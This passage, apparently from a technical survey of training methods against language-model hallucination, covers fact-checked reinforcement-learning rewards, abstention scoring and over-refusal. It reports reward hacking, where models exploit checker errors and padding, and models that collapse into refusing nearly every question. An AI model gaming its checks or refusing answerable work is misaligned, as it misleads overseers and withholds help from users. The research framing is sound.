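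A gentler approach penalises overconfidence in general. In ordinary fine-tuning, the target gives all the probability to the word that appears in the text. After "The student did well in", that word may be "physics", but "maths" would have been just as reasonable. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (Nguyen, He et al., 2025) adds a second loss term that penalises a small model when its probabilities differ from those of a larger teacher model, so the small model learns to give some probability to the alternatives.

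One experiment tested whether summaries of news articles were faithful to the source. On XSum, the share that one detector judged consistent with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2% in Llama 2 7B, from 79.2% to 80.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 76.0% to 77.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B. These results come from the best of several settings, and some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. A second detector gave Llama 2 a slightly lower score than before. The experiment doesn't test knowledge of the world, where learning from a teacher model's softer probabilities may help less. If the teacher favors a wrong birthday, for example, the smaller model learns to favor it too.

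## Reinforcement learning with fact-checked rewards

Developers collect preference pairs before training starts. Training then changes the model, which may make new mistakes that none of the pairs cover. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model keeps writing new answers and a checker scores each one.

In training for long answers, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. A second model splits each answer into atomic claims, a program searches for evidence about each claim, and a judging model checks whether the evidence supports it. A formula turns the verdicts into a reward for each answer. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable, and the process repeats with the updated model on the next prompt.

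The methods below all use versions of an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In its standard form, the strength and direction of the push on answer *i* depend on

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

where *r* is the reward and *n* is the number of answers to the prompt. Suppose the reward is simply the share of supported claims, and four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the best answer gets +1.4, the worst gets −1.4 and the other two get 0. If all four earned the same reward, the model would learn nothing from that prompt. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

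### Why a correct final answer is not enough

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them largely on mathematics and programming. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. Ren, Qiao and colleagues point out in *KnowRL* that if the model invents a fact on the way to a correct answer, training makes the invented fact more likely too.

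Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, compared models with and without this kind of training. TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA measure the share of truthful answers, and HaluEval-QA measures how often a model picks the correct one of two answers:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
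| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 36.7% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 8.8% | 14.6% | 4.6% |

The Llama pair is weaker evidence than the DeepSeek pair because R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, not through reinforcement learning. Random guessing on HaluEval-QA would score about 50%, so a score of 14.6% probably reflects unusable replies as well as factual errors. For the DeepSeek pair, Li and Ng read 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to a mistake in its reasoning.

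In long answers, too, the reasoning models tested were less accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2026) reports factual precision across six benchmarks of 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% for R1. Precision was 51.4% for Qwen2.5 32B and 38.3% for QwQ 32B, a reasoning model of the same size.

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation. If only one answer in a hundred is correct, the other 99 give the model no signal, and the typical variation in the updates is about ten times their average size. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal. A model has to keep varying its answers to find correct ones, and Li and Ng argue that this variation produces more false statements. Their argument explains well why training can stall, but less convincingly why fabrication increases.

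The choice of training questions may matter more. Xilun Chen and colleagues suspect that reasoning models hallucinate more because their training concentrates on mathematics and code. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), Fan, Hao and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on factual questions, rewarding only a correct final answer and the right format. Average accuracy on five factual tests rose from 30.3% to 32.6%, which fits Chen and colleagues' view. So rewarding correct answers doesn't always make a model less accurate, although accuracy doesn't measure whether the reasoning was true.

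### Rewarding each step

Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO, also rewards true statements in the reasoning. A checking model compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages that come with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. With *N* sentences, the total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j$$

where *R*<sub>answer</sub> is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *f<sub>j</sub>* is the score of sentence *j*. A correct answer that follows four contradicted sentences earns 1 − 1 = 0. A wrong answer that follows four supported sentences earns 0 + 1 = 1.

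Ordinary GRPO makes every word of an answer more likely if the answer's reward is above average, and less likely if it is below. FSPO reverses this for contradicted sentences in above-average answers and for supported sentences in below-average ones. A false step therefore becomes less likely even when it leads to a correct answer.

The training set combined 2,000 factual questions with about 8,000 mathematics problems. These are the scores before and after training:

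| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (chat) | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

Some of this gain comes from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the sentence scores, so the better comparison is with ordinary GRPO on the same data. FSPO beat GRPO on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, with answers of about the same length.

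Fan and colleagues later re-ran FSPO with a lighter form of training and different questions. Average accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 3.7 points across four models. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.3 points, compared with 14.7 in the original study.

### Precision, detail and relevance

FSPO needs a reference answer and supporting passages for every training question. Open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a hospital, have no single reference answer. For these, Xilun Chen and colleagues, whose Meta project first appeared in August 2025, built a reward from claim counts. If an answer has *T* claims and a search supports *F* of them, it earns

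$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,B$$

where *B* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

The first term rewards precision, which a model can raise by writing less. The second term offsets this incentive by rewarding every supported claim, though each extra claim adds less than the one before.

Rewarding detail also lets a model raise its score by adding correct facts about something else. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave a long, accurate account of immigration law. The third term discourages such answers. For this term, the model from before training writes its own answer to the prompt and then judges which of the two answers is better.

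The table below compares three invented answers, with *λ* at 0.01 and *μ* at 0.1. It assumes that the judge prefers only the first answer to its own:

| Answer | Plain precision, *F*/*T* | *F*/(*T* + 1) | Detail | Relevance | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, nine right | 0.90 | 0.818 | 0.023 | 0.100 | 0.941 |
| Two claims, both right | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.678 |
| Ten claims, all right, off topic | 1.00 | 0.909 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.933 |

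Under plain precision, the two-claim answer scores higher than the ten-claim answer with one error. Under the full reward, it scores much lower, mostly because of the extra 1 in the denominator. The detail term contributes very little to the change. Xilun Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also limits a perfect two-claim answer to 0.67, while a perfect fifty-claim answer can score 0.98.

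The off-topic ten-claim answer scores lower than the other ten-claim answer only because of the relevance term. Without that term, the off-topic answer would score 0.933 and the other 0.841. The term gives limited protection, because an off-topic answer with twenty correct claims would score 0.983, higher than both.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, first by imitation on its own most accurate answers and then with different versions of the reward. Each figure is an average over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's:

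| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, *λ* = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, *λ* = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

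The main model is rewarded for precision and relevance, but not for detail. Training cut its unsupported claims by about half and increased its supported ones, so it didn't become more accurate just by saying less. The model rewarded only for precision also wrote no fewer supported facts, probably because of the extra 1 in the reward's denominator. Its problem was irrelevance, which adding the detail reward made worse.

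Direct preference optimisation reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. That comparison exaggerates the advantage of reinforcement learning, because the preference pairs ranked answers by precision alone. Reinforcement learning with the precision term alone had a win rate of 43.5%, a much smaller lead over direct preference optimisation. The tests cover factual prompts, so they don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or programming.

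### All or nothing

Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler rule in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. (Xilun Chen led Meta's work.) Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker, Qwen3 32B, reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims. The researchers retrieved the documents before training by running a web search for each prompt.

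The binary rule removes the benefit of padding. If nine of an answer's ten claims are correct, adding ten obvious truths raises its precision from 90% to 95%, but the answer still gets no reward because it contains an error.

The rule also favors shorter answers. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a two-claim answer earns the reward 81% of the time and a ten-claim answer only 35% of the time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model has to counteract this incentive. When Tong Chen and colleagues reduced that penalty to a third of its strength, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

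For Qwen3 8B, they compared the binary reward with several alternatives. The figures for biographies and WildHallucination, a set of questions about varied subjects, show the share of claims that the evidence didn't support. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general instructions, and the last column includes tests of mathematics, code and knowledge:

| Training | Unsupported, biographies | Unsupported, WildHallucination | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
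|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Preference pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore as reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. Qwen3 4B improved similarly. Its share of unsupported claims across the two tests fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, while its average score on the general tests slipped from 58.7 to 58.2. The researchers stopped training when the score on any general test dropped by more than 10%, so they used these tests to choose the models as well as to evaluate them.

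On short questions, the improvement came almost entirely from declining to answer, which also earns the full reward. The error rate of Qwen3 8B on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, but the model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, up from 20.2% before training, so it had learned almost no new facts.

An outside test was less favorable. *Only Say What You Know*, which proposes a competing method, retrained several models with both the VeriScore reward and the binary reward. It scored them with VeriScore's F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims:

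| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

On biographies, Qwen3 8B scored 39.9 before training with the binary reward and 40.1 after. Removing three quarters of the wrong claims while keeping the correct ones should have raised this score noticeably. The large gains for the Qwen3 models may therefore depend on details of the original set-up, although the training prompts were different and researchers may put less effort into tuning a rival method than their own.

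### Searching before training

Both kinds of reward need evidence about each new answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) describes a method of the same name, KLCF, that does all its searching in advance.

The base model first answers each training prompt eight times. Other models extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims for each prompt, minus duplicates and unimportant details, become a checklist. A small model also learns from the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

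During reinforcement learning, a program compares each new answer with the checklist. Suppose the checklist has ten facts, and an answer gets six right, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its precision on the checklist is 6/7, or 0.86. If the small model gives the answer's claims an average score of 0.80, the factual reward is

$$\tfrac14(0.60)+\tfrac14(0.86)+\tfrac12(0.80)\approx 0.76$$

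The reward also includes smaller terms for format, length and general quality. The checklist contains only facts that the base model has already produced, so training encourages the model to state what it knows rather than teaching it new facts.

The results depend heavily on the starting model. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 64, with a maximum of 100%:

| Starting model | FActScore | Precision on LongFact | Recall on LongFact |
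|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 36.6% → 55.0% | 60.0% → 67.5% | 52.2% → 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (base) | 46.8% → 61.2% | 68.5% → 70.4% | 61.4% → 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (base) | 40.0% → 59.3% | 69.1% → 74.7% | 53.1% → 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (chat) | 61.1% → 65.0% | 78.8% → 80.8% | 41.2% → 68.6% |

The large gains in FActScore are for base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. After KLCF, the 14B base model scored 61.2%, about the same as the 14B chat model without KLCF. KLCF raised the chat model's FActScore by only 4 points.

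On LongFact, the chat model changed mainly by making more claims per answer. Based on the averages, supported claims rose from about 26 to 44 per answer, and unsupported claims from about 7 to 10. Precision rose slightly, but a reader would probably see more false or unsupported statements in each answer. A judge preferred the longer answers 97.6% of the time.

Li, Wang and colleagues also varied the reward weights for the 14B base model. With the truth score alone, precision on LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia, rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. With the checklist alone, recall rose slightly and precision fell slightly. A developer can therefore adjust the weights to favor precision or recall, but can't maximize both at once.

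### Counting mentions instead of judging claims

CorVer (Fan et al., May 2026) scores each sentence without a judge. A small model extracts a subject and an object from the sentence, and a program counts how often their words appear close together in Wikipedia. The sentence gets a reward of −0.2 for no matches, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to nineteen, and +0.1 for twenty or more. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

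The count ignores the relation between the subject and the object. "Dante was born in Florence" and "Dante died in Florence" contain the same pair and get the same reward, although he died in Ravenna. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those with at least twenty matches were correct, compared with 24% of those with none. The reward therefore encourages many false sentences and penalises some true ones about rare facts.

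Despite these mistakes, accuracy improved in all six models tested. These are averages over five sets of questions, including the results for FSPO under the same conditions:

| Model | Original | FSPO | CorVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.3% | 33.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 44.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.6% | 29.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.4% | 34.6% | 37.7% |

Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and OLMo 2 13B, each gained 11 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the counts while keeping the reward for correct answers reduced the gain from 7.4 points to 2.2.

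Fact-checked rewards improved accuracy, but it is less clear that they made the reasoning more truthful. Fan and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.2 3B and found that the share of supported facts in the reasoning rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%. The model wrote slightly more facts than before, and the number of unsupported facts per answer stayed at about 0.25. The gain in accuracy may therefore come from better recall of facts the model already had.

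CorVer also gives the model no incentive to abstain, because it penalizes refusals as much as wrong answers. If Qwen3 8B answered every question both before and after training, its error rate fell from 67.6% to 62.3%, a relative reduction of 8%.

### Vague claims and missing evidence

A reward based on the share of supported claims gives equal credit to "the hospital was founded in 1736" and "the hospital serves its community". The second claim is less likely to be wrong, so training can make answers vaguer. Tong Chen and colleagues found that their model trained with VeriScore wrote general statements where the model trained with the binary reward gave details. This vagueness probably contributed to the VeriScore model's drop on AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2.

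An example from Xilun Chen and colleagues shows both the benefit and the drawback. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave a false founding date and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as one of its psychiatrists. The trained model gave the correct year, 1736, and left out the invented people. It also added filler, noting, for example, that Bellevue, like many hospitals, treated patients during the Covid pandemic.

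VeriScore treats inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a model trained on this reward learns to avoid claims that are hard to verify online, even when they are true. CorVer has a similar bias because it gives its largest penalty to sentences with no matches.

The binary reward penalises only contradictions. If the search finds nothing relevant, every answer gets a reward of 1, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This rule avoids penalising true but obscure facts, but it also leaves invented details unpenalised when no retrieved page mentions them. The share of unsupported claims still fell substantially in Tong Chen and colleagues' tests, so penalising contradictions seems to have discouraged other fabrications too. KLCF leaves claims with inconclusive evidence out of the data for its truth model, which keeps that model from learning to treat them as false.

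### When the checker is wrong

Checkers also make plain mistakes, and reinforcement learning can amplify them over time. If a checker wrongly accepts a certain kind of false statement, answers containing it earn high rewards and become more common, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a simplified simulation where the checker accepts some wrong answers. When these wrong answers had an initial share of 0.1, training increased true correctness. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. The reward rose steadily in all three cases, so a developer who watched only the reward would miss the declines in correctness.

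A more accurate checker reduces the problem but usually takes more computation. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer. Xilun Chen and colleagues trained on four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, so checking them one after another would have taken 22 days. They cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running the steps in parallel, but the checking alone used 32 Nvidia H100 chips.

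Training with the binary reward was two to four times as fast as with VeriScore because the binary reward checks the whole answer at once. KLCF's rewards took 2 seconds per answer, compared with about 11 for VeriScore when both ran in parallel, but KLCF first required 20 hours of preparation, which later training runs can reuse. CorVer took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes to train Qwen3 4B or 8B on a single H100, while FSPO took about 10 hours.

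### The same judge in training and testing

If the same judge scores the training answers and the test answers, as in F-DPO, the test can't detect errors that the model has learned to get past that judge.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training judges' scores with those of a reference panel of judges for medical and scientific answers, using lists of criteria. One training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority vote 76–82% of the time. Its scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time narrowed the gap, but the panel still rejected some of the improvements that the stronger judge credited. In Gu and colleagues' results, Mask-DPO similarly improved much more according to the training judge than according to FActScore.

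The main studies of long answers therefore used different judges for training and for the final test. Xilun Chen and colleagues trained with Llama 3.3 70B as the fact-checker and tested with the models from the original VeriScore. For the test, they also used GPT-4o instead of a small Llama model to judge relevance. Tong Chen and colleagues trained with Qwen3 32B and tested with OpenAI models.

Changing the judge model removes errors specific to one judge, but not errors that come from a shared procedure. Both of the Meta team's checkers split answers into claims and look for support in Google results, so both give credit for trivial but true claims, and the same false web page can mislead both. Fan and colleagues suggest that judges may also share knowledge gaps with the models they assess, because both are trained on similar text.

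Human fact-checkers would provide a more independent test, but Xilun Chen and colleagues didn't use them because of the expense, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking the test biographies written before and after training would have cost about $1,500.

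## Penalising wrong answers more than "I don't know"

CorVer gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, and most tests of language models do the same. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model that is 10% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.1 for giving it and 0 for abstaining. Guessing is therefore the better policy, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for any right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

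They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a model to grade chat replies out of 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower (3 or 4, for not helping the user) than a fair reply that contains hallucinations (5 or 6). Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so a method that reduces errors by having the model abstain can appear to make the model worse.

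### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

$$p-L(1-p)$$

This is positive only if *p* is greater than

$$t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold *t* is 3/4, or 75%. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

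A tester can create the same incentive by giving an abstention *t* points and a wrong answer none. At 60% confidence, guessing is then worth 0.6 points and abstaining 0.75. More generally, if the scores for right, abstaining and wrong are *a*, *b* and *c*, answering pays when *p* exceeds (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*). This formula gives the threshold implied by rewards and scores from earlier sections:

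| Scoring rule | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Artificial Analysis's net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL's reward for the answer | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| Penalty of 9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| Tong Chen and colleagues' binary reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The binary reward is an extreme case, because a model that followed it alone would answer only when certain.

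The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only half the time. With a penalty of 3, it will give those answers and lose an average of one point on each.

### An experiment with four leading models

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The percentages below are worked out from the published scores, so they are approximate:

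| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with check | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| GPT-5, with check | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| Grok 4, with check | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with check | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in the first three models and a third in Claude, but it lowered the accuracy of all four. With even a small penalty for wrong answers, it would raise their scores instead. Gemini lost 10 right answers per hundred questions and avoided 19 wrong ones, so the check raises its score if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than about 0.53 points. The break-even penalty is lower for the other three models.

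The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, a method they call an open rubric. Stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 per hundred questions and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, even without the check. So these models can adjust to a stated penalty, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

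With an open rubric, the safeguard also improved scores slightly when errors carried no penalty. But in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the gain is weak evidence about whether abstaining helps.

All this happened at answer time, without any retraining. But a developer who compares two training runs faces the same choice. If one run is right on 71% of questions and wrong on 28%, and the other is right on 61% and wrong on 9%, the first scores higher on accuracy despite making three times as many errors. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward builds this incentive into training, because it makes lucky guesses more probable and never rewards an abstention.

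Kalai and colleagues also compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, first with plain questions and then with a note that only right answers earn credit:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

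GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate when both models guess, so its lower accuracy on plain questions came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge. Most of its abstentions were sensible, because only about one in ten of the extra answers it gave when guessing was right (5.8 right and 55.9 wrong per hundred questions). It could have abstained more often, since even on plain questions it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

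### Supplying refusals as training answers

An early way to train models to abstain was to include expressions of uncertainty or refusals in the fine-tuning answers. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer each question in a training set once and sorted the questions by whether the model was right. The main version accordingly ends each training answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant replaces the answer to every question the model got wrong with a refusal such as "It is not known".

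They tested the variant on short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. Some questions were of the same kinds as in training and others of new kinds. These are the results for LLaMA 13B, assuming that the ordinary model answered everything:

| Questions and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds, ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
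| Familiar kinds, refusals in the answers | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| New kinds, ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
| New kinds, refusals in the answers | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |

Errors fell by more than four fifths, but the model also lost over 40% of its right answers. Part of the loss probably came from setting the labels too early. Before training, LLaMA 13B got 41.5% of the familiar kinds of question right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66.5%. The method therefore taught the model to refuse some questions of a kind it could have learned to answer.

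Smaller models did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. LLaMA 7B answered fewer than 10% of the questions from familiar subjects, and most of its answers were wrong.

### Three-valued rewards

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels, because the model's own current answers determine when abstaining pays. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use the simplest such reward. (This is a different Wei from the one who led SimpleQA.)

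$$r(y)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ \phantom{+}0 & \text{if } y \text{ is an abstention}\\ -1 & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

This corresponds to a penalty of 1, and therefore a threshold of 50%. GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group. If a group of answers to one question contains more wrong answers than right ones, the average is below zero and training makes abstention more likely; if it contains more right ones, training makes abstention less likely. When abstentions and wrong answers both receive a reward of −1, a group containing only those two kinds of reply provides no training signal.

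The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The averages below are for answering from memory and for answering with retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
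| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model answered from memory, TruthRL removed three fifths of the errors, entirely through abstaining, and lost only about one right answer per hundred questions. When it was given documents, about a fifth of the reduction in errors came from extra right answers and the rest from abstaining. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most accurate model in both conditions, but that model had almost entirely stopped abstaining.

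TruthRL made Qwen2.5 7B abstain far more often. Answering from memory, the model got 22.7% of the questions right and 61.4% wrong before training. After training, it got 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong, and abstained on the other 68.5%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining and concluded that zero works best. But they judged the models by right minus wrong answers, which has a penalty of 1 built in. Here are their results for CRAG with documents, along with what each model would score at a penalty of 3:

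| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the most cautious model scores highest, as the threshold rule predicts. The best reward therefore depends on how much an error harms the user.

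### Over-refusal

A model that abstains too readily withholds answers it knows, and in the worst case it stops answering altogether. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. When abstaining also earned 0, the model reached 49.3% accuracy. When abstaining earned 0.05, the model abstained on 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

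By the threshold rule, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. GRPO's arithmetic probably explains the collapse. Early in training, the model seldom completes a search successfully, so a group of eight attempts might contain seven wrong answers and one abstention. GRPO's standard formula divides by the spread of the rewards, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2.6 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. Once the model always abstains, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model has nothing more to learn from.

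The researchers prevented the collapse by first training the model on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger one, and by making the reward depend on the question:

$$r_{\text{abstain}}=1-p^{\gamma}-P$$

Here *p* is how often an earlier version of the model, trained without abstention, got the question right, with a minimum of 0.05. The correction *P* lowers the reward when the model abstains more than expected and raises it when the model abstains less. The constant *γ* sets how strongly the reward encourages answering. With *γ* at 0.2 and no correction, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. Answering and abstaining earn the same reward on average at a success rate of about 25%.

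These are the results after training on the worked examples:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| Varies by question, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Varies by question, *γ* = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With *γ* at 0.2, the model made about as many errors as with a fixed reward of 0.2, but gave about 4 more right answers per hundred questions. The gain is useful, though it was measured on one small model, and the method requires an extra run to estimate *p*. The varying reward also avoided the collapse without the worked examples. In that setting, the model answered 45.9% of questions correctly and 29.5% incorrectly, and abstained on 24.6%.

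Fengji Zhang and colleagues warn that over-refusal may particularly affect people who ask about minority cultures or about subjects documented mainly in less common languages. Models usually know less about these topics, so a reward tied to past success may lead them to refuse such questions more often.

### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning can also remove a model's tendency to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this with mathematics problems they had made unsolvable. In one, the reader must identify a number erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, using the average of the rest, which is impossible without knowing where the list starts. A model trained only to get answers right assumed the list had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

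Ordinary training on solvable problems lowered refusal rates in all four models tested. On one set of unanswerable problems, the refusal rate of the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 30% to 8%.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and use the reward

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is answerable and } y \text{ is correct}\\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is unanswerable and } y \text{ is "I don't know"}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

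The figures below compare training without and with these problems. The factual questions also have no answer, such as where all aliens are located, so any reply other than a refusal counts as an error. AMC23 is a set of 40 solvable competition problems:

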